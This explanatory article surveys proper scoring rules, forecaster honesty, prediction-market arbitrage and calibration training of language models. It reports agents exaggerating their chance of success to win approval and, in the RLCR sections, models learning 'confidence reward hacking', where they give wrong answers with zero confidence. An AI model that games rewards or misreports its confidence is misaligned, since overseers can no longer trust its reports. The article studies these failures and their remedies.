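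False reports also hurt anyone else who reads them. An insurer who sees 0.7 can't tell a 40% plan from a 70% one, and no correction will recover the difference. A cluster of reports at exactly 0.7 would at least show that agents are exaggerating. But a noisy forecaster could avoid creating that cluster by rerunning its procedure until it gets an answer above 0.7. Its reports would then be scattered, and each would come from a real run.

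*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* adds a third goal. It proves that if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the approval threshold, an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and win approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a true report below the threshold doesn't win approval. With a sharp threshold, the agent can achieve any two of the three goals. It can report honestly and sometimes be refused, exaggerate its chance of success, or choose a safer but less useful action (if there is one).

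The result depends on requiring a true report for each plan. Lovén and colleagues note that ordinary calibration isn't enough. Suppose half of the plans have a 50% chance of success, half have a 90% chance, and the approval threshold is 0.7. An agent that reports 0.7 for every plan is perfectly calibrated and always wins approval. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04 per plan, twice as much as exaggerating only the weak plans would, but comparing its reports with outcomes will reveal nothing wrong. The agent can plausibly blame approximation by saying that its method can't distinguish the two kinds of plan.

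Two remedies have been proposed. An enforced commitment can bind the agent to report truthfully and to pass its weaker plans to a trusted person. Or the report can come from a separate critic that is scored for accuracy and has no stake in approval. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and its own approximation errors will make it misjudge whether some plans meet the approval threshold.

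### When only the best score wins

A contest that rewards only the best score is another outside stake. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether a long series of flips will come up heads two thirds of the time or one third. For a forecaster that has seen no flips, the honest probability of heads on each one is 1/2, which gives an average log loss of 0.69. A forecaster that always reports 2/3 averages 0.64 if the hidden toss favours heads and 0.87 if it favours tails.

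The honest forecaster has a lower expected loss, 0.69 against about 0.75. But if one rival always reports 2/3 and another always reports 1/3, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series. Each rival wins about half the time, so a forecaster that cares only about winning should bet on the hidden toss. The same applies to a set of political questions that all depend on one election.

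Approximate inference can produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive. A Markov chain that gets stuck among the hypotheses favouring heads will also give 2/3 for every flip, and so will a variational method that covers only one of the two possibilities. One series of outcomes isn't enough to distinguish the gambler from the faulty method, but repeating the contest with new hidden tosses will show that both score poorly on average.

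### When the record of outcomes is wrong

A forecaster with no outside stake can still score better by misreporting if some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for an automated system that used web searches to settle forecasting questions. They use a simple model to show that such errors reward *clamping*, which means raising any report below some limit t to t and lowering any report above 1 − t to 1 − t.

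In their model, all true probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, and the recorder flips a random share η of the outcomes. A forecaster that reports the true probabilities has an expected log loss of 1/2 + η. For one that clamps at t, the expected loss is

1/2 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best limit, t = 2η/(1 + 2η). At this limit, clamping lowers the expected loss by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive for any error rate above zero. With η = 0.05, the best limit is about 0.09, and the expected loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545.

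The gain comes from reports near 0 or 1, for which a single wrong entry in the record produces an enormous log loss.

When the record contains errors, the score still elicits the probability of what the scorer will record, as in the earlier example, although Paleka and colleagues conclude that such errors stop scoring rules from being strictly proper. Here that probability is η + (1 − 2η)p, and a forecaster that reports it has an expected loss of 0.543, lower than with any clamp. Clamping roughly approximates this correction and gives about two thirds of the improvement.

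The same errors can make an honest forecaster look dishonest. If it truthfully reports 0.02 and the recorder flips 5% of outcomes, these events will be recorded as happening 6.8% of the time. That gap of 0.048 is almost as large as the 0.05 lie in the first example. An auditor who doesn't know the error rate may conclude that the forecaster used a bad method or lied.

### When other people profit from the error

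In the cases so far, the forecaster or its designer has gained. In a prediction market, traders can profit from a forecaster's approximation errors. Many of these markets use a *market maker*, a program that always offers to buy and sell at its current prices.

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule turns a proper score into a program of this kind. The prices are a probability forecast, and any trader may change them. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, explain that under the logarithmic version a trader's profit is the log score of the new forecast minus that of the old one. A trader who cares only about the next trade therefore does best to move the prices to its true beliefs. The market maker pays for these improvements, but if it starts with equal prices for n outcomes, its total loss can't exceed B ln n.

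This guarantee assumes that the program can compute its prices. Chen and colleagues prove that computing them exactly is extremely hard when bets concern combinations of events. Even if traders may bet only on statements such as "the pump or the valve has failed", a fast way to compute exact prices would also be a fast way to count the combinations of working and broken parts that make every statement in a list true. The same difficulty arises with bets that one horse will beat another. A large market of this kind therefore has to approximate its prices.

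The simplest approximation is to price related bets separately. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2010 US college basketball tournament as an example. Duke and Cornell would have met in the fifth round, so at most one could win five games. Suppose separate markets put the probability of five wins at 0.6 for each team. Under the log score with B = 1, a trader can move both prices to 0.5 and make at least 0.04 whatever happens, a risk-free profit known as *arbitrage*.

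Kroer and colleagues show that incoherent prices always allow arbitrage, and that the largest guaranteed profit is the divergence between the current prices and the nearest coherent ones. The earlier result about incoherent forecasts has the same geometry. If a market based on the Brier score prices both an event and its negation at 0.6, a trader can make a guaranteed profit of 0.02, the same amount a forecaster needlessly loses by reporting those probabilities.

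Separate markets keep the total loss bounded, because each has its own limit. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) warns that with other approximations, traders may exploit the errors to inflict a large or even infinite loss on the market maker. Suppose the market maker estimates its prices by random sampling, and quotes 0.58 for a share one minute and 0.62 the next. A trader who buys at the first price and sells at the second makes 0.04 per share, and can repeat this for as long as the quotes keep fluctuating. The losses can keep growing even if the estimates are right on average, because traders choose which quotes to trade on. If a forecaster instead reports only once, unbiased noise adds only the variance to its expected loss.

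Some approximations avoid this. For bets on the finishing positions of n horses, Chen and colleagues keep a table of n² prices instead of tracking every possible order of finish. After each small trade, the program adjusts the affected prices, then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to about 1 again. Chen and colleagues show that the market maker's loss stays bounded.

Kroer and colleagues have the market maker search for the nearest coherent prices between trades and move to them, so that outsiders can't profit from arbitrage. The search can take exponentially long in the worst case, but they expected typical cases to be easier. They tested it on about 88,000 trades from a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible outcomes. A faster method, which checks only a list of simple constraints, removes some of the arbitrage. Once enough games had finished for the full search to run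 quickly, the full search gave more accurate forecasts than the simpler method.

One reason given for removing arbitrage is to attract traders who bring information rather than computing power. But traders who hunt for arbitrage also audit prices, finding and correcting errors at their own expense. They do this only when the profit exceeds the cost of looking. Under the Brier score, an informed trader who corrects a price that is wrong by 0.05 can expect a profit of 0.0025 times B, the same small amount that failed to deter the false report.

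## Can a score make a forecaster say how approximate its answer is?

Auditors and traders would know where to look for errors if every forecast came with an honest statement of how approximate it was. Suppose two systems both report a 50% chance of an event, but one computed its exact posterior and the other guessed. No score based on a single report and a single outcome can make both systems reveal how they reached their answer. A score can do this if it also uses further evidence, such as the result of a longer computation or a later report from the same forecaster.

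### Why one outcome is not enough

A forecaster can express doubt about a probability p by reporting a *second-order* forecast, which is a distribution over the values p might have. Suppose p is a coin's chance of heads. A forecaster that knows nothing about the coin might treat every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A forecaster that has studied the coin might have a distribution concentrated near one half, such as Beta(50,50), which has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Both forecasters give the next toss a 50% chance of heads.

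A score can assign a second-order report one loss if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. As in the bridge example, the forecaster's expected loss then depends only on m, its average value of p, and not on the spread of its belief. Both forecasters have m = 1/2, so they expect the same loss from any given report. If the ignorant forecaster's honest report were its only best report, the knowledgeable forecaster would also do best by giving that report instead of its own honest one.

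Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this problem because many neural networks are trained on losses meant to produce second-order forecasts. A common loss averages an ordinary score over the reported distribution, then adds a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. With the Brier score, the average alone is lowest when the report has no spread, so every network would report a single value for p with no uncertainty. The penalty restores some spread, but the developer sets how much. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best report is roughly a bell curve around m with a variance of λ/2. With λ = 0.02, both coin forecasters would report a standard deviation of 0.1.

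Bengs and colleagues state impossibility theorems for two classes of loss. In one class, some report has a lower loss than another even though it gave the actual outcome less probability. Their remaining condition then implies that, for yes-or-no events, this report has the lower loss whichever outcome occurs, so a forecaster whose true belief matches the other report would never state that belief.

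The other class contains continuous losses that are always lower for the report whose average gives more probability to what happened. According to the theorem, none of these is proper. That seems too strong, because the Brier score of the report's average belongs to this class and is proper, though not strictly proper, since it doesn't depend on the report's spread. Bengs and colleagues note that their two cases don't cover every loss, but the averaging argument above does, and it rules out any strictly proper score of this kind.

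They suggest that the trouble arises because the score compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, when it would need to compare that distribution with a probability.

### Two tosses of the same coin

A second toss separates the two beliefs. The chance of two heads is the average of p², which equals m² plus the variance of the belief:

| Belief about the coin | Chance of heads | Chance of two heads | Chance of heads after one head |
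|---|---|---|---|
| Every p equally likely | 0.5 | 0.3333 | 0.667 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.5 | 0.2525 | 0.505 |
| Certainly fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An ordinary proper score for the event "two heads" now rewards a forecaster for revealing its spread. An ignorant forecaster that pretends to hold the Beta(50,50) belief adds about 0.0065 to its expected Brier loss. The incentive is much weaker for small spreads, since a forecaster with the Beta(50,50) belief that claims the coin is certainly fair adds only 0.000006.

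Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained neural networks this way. Their models predict two independent answers to the same question and see the first answer before predicting the second. They call this cheating, because an expert who already knows the right probabilities gains nothing by looking. The amount of cheating gives the variance:

variance = chance of the answer × (its chance after seeing it once − its chance beforehand).

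For the ignorant forecaster, this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated exactly when its averages and variances for the true probabilities are correct within each group of inputs it can't distinguish. Training requires only the log score of the pair.

The researchers tested the method on images that more than 50 people had each labelled, asking networks to predict the share of people choosing each label. Their best pair-trained network estimated its squared error, summed over ten labels, at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which measured uncertainty by how much its members disagreed, estimated 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image, the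 pair-trained network estimated 0.153 against an actual 0.150. The ensemble still estimated 0.014 when its actual error was 0.148, which shows that disagreement between approximate forecasters can miss most of their error.

In another test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π. They divided the probability the model gave each statement by the probability it gave after seeing that same statement. For a calibrated model, 1 minus this ratio is an upper limit on the share of false statements. Suppose a model hasn't learned a digit and outputs "it is a 7" with probability 0.02, or 0.2 after seeing that answer. The ratio is 0.1, so up to 90% of such statements may be false. In the experiment, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a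 few malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. Its example is a model that gives many X-ray scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. One doctor's label per scan can't separate these two cases, but two independent labels can, because the doctors disagree on half of the scans if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

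Half the rate of disagreement is also the expected Brier loss that no better model could remove. This loss is 0.25 for the ambiguous scans and 0 for the clear ones. These figures are averages over all the scans with the same forecast, so they don't show whether a particular scan is ambiguous or clear.

More labels reveal more about the distribution of p, but k labels determine only its first k moments (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ). For example, a coin equally likely to have a 21% or a 79% chance of heads gives almost the same probabilities for two tosses as a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Telling these two distributions apart requires the probabilities for four tosses.

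### When there is no second draw

Many questions have only one outcome. A patient recovers or doesn't, and the bridge in the earlier example closes this year or stays open. Ahdritz and colleagues describe this limitation as inherent to the task. If a model can't distinguish the cases in a group and each has a single outcome, we can't tell from the data which cases are really uncertain and which are clear ones that the model has confused.

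Checking a mathematical fact again gives the same result, not a new random draw. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it will be a 7 on every check. A forecaster that gives this a 10% chance must also give "a 7 on both checks" a 10% chance, whether it has spent a month on the problem or no time at all. The π experiment had pairs of separate draws only because the researchers chose at random which true statement to make about each digit.

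Even repeated outcomes may measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Suppose a system computes its posterior exactly and finds every bias of a coin equally likely. Its honest probability of two heads in two flips is 1/3, rather than the 1/4 it would give if it knew the coin was fair. The difference reflects how much the system could still learn from more flips, not how approximate its calculation was.

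To isolate the calculation, a client needs two outcomes that are independent given the exact posterior probability. It can use a slow but accurate sampler to draw two hypotheses separately and simulate one outcome from each. Ahdritz and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one that can answer each question as often as needed. But if the sampler shares the forecaster's bias, the simulated pairs will have it too.

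### Reporting a range

A forecaster that can't justify any distribution over p might instead report a set of probabilities, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) calls a forecaster honest if the set it reports matches the set it believes. The paper first looks for a score that makes the honest report do at least as well as any other, for every probability in the believed set.

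No useful score can make a forecaster report how approximate its answer is. Let p be the probability of the event. Whatever p is, a forecaster that can't rule out any probability must do at least as well by reporting "0 to 1" as by reporting any single number. But reporting p must also do at least as well as "0 to 1" for a forecaster that believes exactly p, so the two reports must have the same expected score at every p. The expected score of a fixed report such as "0 to 1" is a straight line in p, so G, the curve of expected scores for honest reports, must be straight too. A forecaster then has no reason to prefer reporting its own probability to any other. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a score that ignores the report is proper in this sense.

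Singh and colleagues then add a decision maker that uses the forecast and announces in advance how it will turn a set of probabilities into an action. The forecaster receives a share of the decision maker's payoff. Suppose the decision maker picks a number and incurs its Brier loss. If it always picks the midpoint, then "0.4 to 0.6", "0.3 to 0.7" and plain 0.5 all earn the forecaster the same. If it guards against the worst case, it picks the number in the range nearest to 1/2, so every range that contains 1/2 earns the same. Singh and colleagues prove that any fixed rule has this weakness if it always prefers one action to another when the first has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set.

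The proposed solution is to choose the rule for acting on the range at random, after the forecaster has reported it. The decision maker draws a weight w between 0 and 1 and acts on a weighted average of the two ends of the range, with weight w on the upper end. When reporting, the forecaster knows the distribution of w but not its value. In a simulation, a forecaster that believed "0.4 to 0.6" got its best expected score only by reporting that range.

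This works only if the forecaster calculates its expected score with the same w, treating the true probability as the same mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 that the decision maker uses. A forecaster that averages over its uncertainty, as the programs in earlier sections do, would use 0.5 whatever the value of w. If it reported "0.4 to 0.6", the decision maker would usually act on a number other than 0.5. That would add 0.0033 to the forecaster's expected Brier loss, so it does best by leaving out the range.

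### Scoring against a longer computation

Uncertainty about an exact posterior is easier to check than uncertainty about a coin's bias, because on a small problem someone can calculate p and compare the second-order report with p itself, rather than only with outcomes.

*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment that asks people how approximate their answers are. Subjects earn a fixed amount if their stated belief is within three percentage points of the true Bayesian posterior, and then report how confident they are that it is. Under a further payment rule, they do best by reporting that confidence truthfully, and the rule does not distort the stated belief.

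However, paying for a near miss changes which belief is best to state. If a client paid the bridge program for coming within three percentage points of p, the program would do better to report 0.03, which has a 49% chance of being close enough. Its best attainable report, 1/12, has a 28% chance.

On large problems, a client can run a longer computation and use its result, R, as the reference. The forecaster doesn't yet know R, just as it doesn't know next quarter's economic growth, so it can report a distribution for R and the client can score it with the CRPS.

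Suppose R will be the exact posterior. The system that guessed 50% has a uniform distribution for R from 0 to 1, while the system that computed exactly is certain that R will be 0.5. The guesser's expected loss is 0.167 if it reports its uniform distribution and 0.25 if it reports certainty that R will be 0.5. The exact system's loss is 0 if it reports that certainty and 0.083 if it reports the uniform distribution. Each system therefore does best by reporting its actual distribution. The client can use less computing time by running the longer computation for only a random sample of questions.

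A client that wants a single number can penalize a report q by (q − R)², which makes the best report the forecaster's expected value of R. That value minus the raw output is the *expected correction*. For the bridge program, the raw output is 0 and the expected correction is 1/12. After the program makes that correction, its expected further correction is zero, and only the spread shows how approximate its answer is.

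These scores measure distance from R, which may be wrong. If the client's reference comes from the variational method that gave 1% to a 16% event, a forecaster with the same bias gets a perfect score for reporting 1% with no spread. A forecaster that found the correct 16% by sampling would lose about 0.02 for reporting it. If the client scored a random half of the questions by the Brier score on real outcomes, without telling the forecaster which half, the second forecaster's best report would still be only about 8.5%.

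A noisy reference causes a smaller problem. If R is the share of 100 independent draws in which the event occurs, even a forecaster with the exact probability, p = 0.5, should report a standard deviation of 0.05 for R. The client can subtract this sampling error because its size is known, which isn't possible with an unknown bias.

### A better-informed forecaster as the reference

The reference can also be another forecaster's prediction, which helps when nobody will ever learn the outcome. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market in which people give forecasts one at a time and see all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. When it ends, it pays most participants for how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the log score and treating the final forecast as the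 true probability. The last few participants receive a flat fee.

Using a peer's forecast as the reference can encourage hedging. Suppose everyone starts at 50% and sees private clues that are each right 80% of the time. A forecaster with one clue, which favours the event, believes the event is 80% likely. If the peer also has one clue, the peer will forecast either 80% or 20%. The forecaster expects that forecast to average 61%, so does best by reporting 61%. If the peer has five clues, the best report is 74%, and it approaches 80% as the number of the peer's clues grows.

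If the reference does see the earlier report, a participant may gain by misleading it. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with both problems by placing enough other participants between each person and the final forecast. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone could still repeat the same number regardless of their clues, but they would earn nothing because no forecast would improve on the one before.

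The proof assumes that participants share a prior, reason perfectly and have clues that are independent given the outcome. Repeated runs of one AI model easily satisfy the first assumption but usually not the last, because they share training data and methods. If all the runs make the same mistake, the market will reward the earlier ones for agreeing with the final one.

Agreement can also hide information. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether their results match. Both say 50%, and neither learns anything from the other's forecast, although together they know the answer. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) studies agreements of this kind. The two coin results are independent at first but become dependent once the outcome is known. Alice and Bob could each predict the other's forecast perfectly, so a score based on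 that forecast would reward both for claiming that they had nothing left to learn.

A forecaster may even gain by withholding information from its reference. Neyman considers experts who can reveal their clues to the person collecting forecasts, while teams of experts predict what that person will believe. If only Bob has revealed his toss, the collector's probability is 50%, and Alice can predict this exactly. If she reveals her toss as well, the collector will know the answer, but Alice has seen only her own toss and can't predict which answer it will be. She therefore does better by withholding her toss. An AI system that passes partial results to the longer computation used to score it could have the same incentive.

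### Letting the forecaster revise its answer

A client can avoid needing an outside reference by taking two reports from the same forecaster at different times. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) shows that, with payments based on these reports and a single outcome, the client can find out what information the forecaster expects to receive, and later what it has learned. An earlier version, *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information*, describes a protocol in which the forecaster chooses a payoff function from a menu shortly before the outcome is known.

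A simple scheme of this type separates the two systems that report 50%. The client lets each system replace its report after more computing, in exchange for a penalty of 0.04 added to its Brier loss. The guesser expects that learning the exact posterior would lower its loss by 1/12, or about 0.083, so it accepts. The exact system expects no improvement and declines. Varying the penalty would show how much improvement each system expects. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) reaches the related conclusion that contracts based on predictions can distinguish experts from non-experts when expertise is the ability to acquire information and refine beliefs.

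Because the final score depends on the real outcome, this scheme doesn't reward a forecaster for matching a biased reference. But the forecaster also bears the burden of the extra computing. If that burden exceeds 0.043 on the same scale, the guesser will decline the offer too, and the client won't be able to distinguish it from the exact system. A forecaster that hasn't detected the bias in its method will also decline, because it has found nothing to correct.

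## What happens when language models are trained on proper scores?

The designs so far assume a forecaster that already chooses its reports to get the best expected score. A language model has to learn this, and developers can teach it by using a proper score as a training reward. Its stated confidence then becomes much better calibrated on questions like those in its training, but improves less reliably on others. However, a reward that makes honest confidence optimal can also make a wrong answer optimal, and a model can become well calibrated largely by lowering all its confidences.

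### From an answer to a reward

Under the usual reward for correct answers alone, a lucky guess earns as much as a sure answer, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a proper score, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It does this 32 times for each question.
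2. A program checks each answer against the correct one.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier loss of its confidence.
4. The training algorithm makes responses that earned more than the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. The last step uses a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as do most of the studies below.

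### Which probability the reward elicits

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the probability that the checker will accept it, given what the model has written. This probability need not be an exact posterior, which for a mathematical solution would be 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues note that a model with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. If the model can't tell a group of solutions apart and 70% of them are right, its best confidence in each is 0.7.

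How answers are checked also affects what confidence the score rewards. When Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each draw on several paragraphs, an answer counted as right only if it matched the stored text exactly. The best confidence therefore allows for the risk that a true answer is worded differently.

Developers can instead ask a model for its chance of success before it answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes this task. Suppose a model's answers to a question are right half the time. Before it answers, the best confidence to report is 0.5, but after it has written an answer and checked the steps, the best confidence might be 0.9.

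Some training methods score each confidence against a mixture of that answer's result and the average result for the question. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, prove that the best report is then a mixture of the chance that this answer is right and the chance, before answering, that the model would succeed. With equal weights and many answers per question, the best report in this example would be about 0.7, which matches neither chance.

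### When a wrong answer earns more

A model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If its best guess is right with probability p and it reports p, its expected reward under RLCR is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), or −0.25 when p = 0.5. The model could earn 0 instead by answering "banana" to every question with a confidence of 0.

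A surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under each of the rewards in this table, so a negative number means that the model does better to answer wrongly:

| Reward | Best guess has p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Minus Brier loss alone | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
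| Correctness minus log loss | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. The model honestly reports a confidence of 0 in a useless answer.

They also give a general test for whether a proper score rewards a model for choosing likelier answers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, its expected reward is G(p) = pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). A proper score makes this curve convex, but the model does better with likelier answers only if the curve also rises. Its slope at p is f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must never get a lower reward than a wrong one with the same confidence. Because the curve is convex, this only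 needs to be checked near a confidence of 0.

Under the Brier score alone, a right answer given with zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a bonus of 1 for correctness is exactly enough to offset the difference. Under the log score, the loss for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough. Tan and colleagues point out that developers can still use the log score if they scale it down to about a fifth and keep confidences between 1/203 and 202/203.

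To see whether models really learn to do this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on four sets of questions. With the Brier or log score alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four. The other rewards had these effects on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs missing:

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
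| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The largest proportional drop in accuracy was on the hard questions. This fits the theory, because a doubled Brier loss favours a wrong answer when p is below 0.5, and the log loss favours one when p is below about 0.65. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

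The theory doesn't predict everything. On hard problems from the BigMath dataset, the model was right about a third of the time, and doubling the Brier loss hardly changed that. On another math dataset, DeepMath-103K, the same doubled loss reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy problems. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which passes the test, also cut accuracy on those easy problems, from 53% to 33%. A reward that passes the test removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but training with it can still lower accuracy for other reasons.

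Some strictly proper rewards penalize overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on these rewards tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the others. We would expect this if training stops short of the optimum.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Two later studies, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), also compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. All three studies measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. An error of 0.20 means confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

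| Study | Model and training questions | Similar questions: correctness alone | Similar questions: RLCR | Other questions: correctness alone | Other questions: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
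| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

RLCR reduced the error in every row. On other kinds of question, training on correctness alone made every model's calibration worse than before training, while RLCR made it better. But an error of 0.20 to 0.31 is still large. The theorem that links proper losses to calibration does not apply here, because it covers only questions from the same source as the training data.

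In the first row, most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63% of the time, but its confidence averaged nearly 100%. RLCR lowered its Brier loss from 0.37 to 0.21 at almost the same accuracy. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 would alone have lowered the loss to 0.24.

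The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. RLCR usually reduced accuracy only slightly, although Lee and Lee found that the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 59% to 52%.

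Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward as RLCR from a different starting point. They imagine a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and a program gives the user the answer if c is at least t and otherwise declines. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the model's reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

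The researchers first tried putting t in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer, but it declined about equally often whatever t was. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematical problems with the averaged reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, its smoothed calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training on correctness alone. GPT-5's error was 0.16, but it solved 68% of the problems, compared with the small model's 40%.

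On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the small model's calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after. It was right only 6% of the time, so its average confidence was probably still around 50%. It would have been almost perfectly calibrated if it had given every answer a confidence of 6%.

### Why models repeat the same confidences

Before calibration training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. They used the same few high values for right and wrong answers, and still did so after RLCR. On one set of math problems, the trained Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

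The training method is part of the cause, because a model learns only from the confidences it writes. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.5, and the model writes 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%. The strength of the push toward 0.5 is the share of responses that use 0.5, multiplied by how far the expected reward for 0.5 exceeds the average. That is 0.01 × 0.158, or about 0.0016. If the model used the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, about 25 times as strong.

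Wang and colleagues therefore add a preparatory stage. They collect 50 responses to each question and assign each response a new confidence, which is the average of the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not). The model then trains on an equal number of responses at every confidence level, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from the correct ones. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions.

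Fan and colleagues argue that writing confidence as text is itself the problem. A model that writes 0.6 or 0.8 at random gets the usual penalty for noise, 0.01 of Brier loss. Always writing the same number in the same situation would avoid the penalty, but in practice models also write the same few numbers in different situations. Sampling also makes learning harder, because the training algorithm gets a score only for the number the model wrote and can't calculate how a slightly higher or lower number would have changed that score.

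CREDO reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's reported confidence is the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the total probability of both. This number changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the algorithm can calculate directly how to adjust them to reduce the squared error. In tests on mathematics and programming, CREDO had better accuracy and calibration than methods that have the model write out its confidence.

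Wu and colleagues also compared written confidence with the predictions of the *critic*, a second network in their training algorithm that learns directly from outcomes to predict the reward. The critic's predictions, used as confidence, had a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME, a third of the error for written confidence. On the unfamiliar questions in SimpleQA, however, the critic's error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for written confidence.

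### Confidence in several answers

A model's confidence in one answer doesn't show how likely it considers each alternative. If a model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.4, a doctor would also want to know whether it gives pneumonia 0.3 or 0.01. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to responses that contain several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss of the confidences. If only one answer can be right, an additional reward discourages confidences that add up to more than 1.

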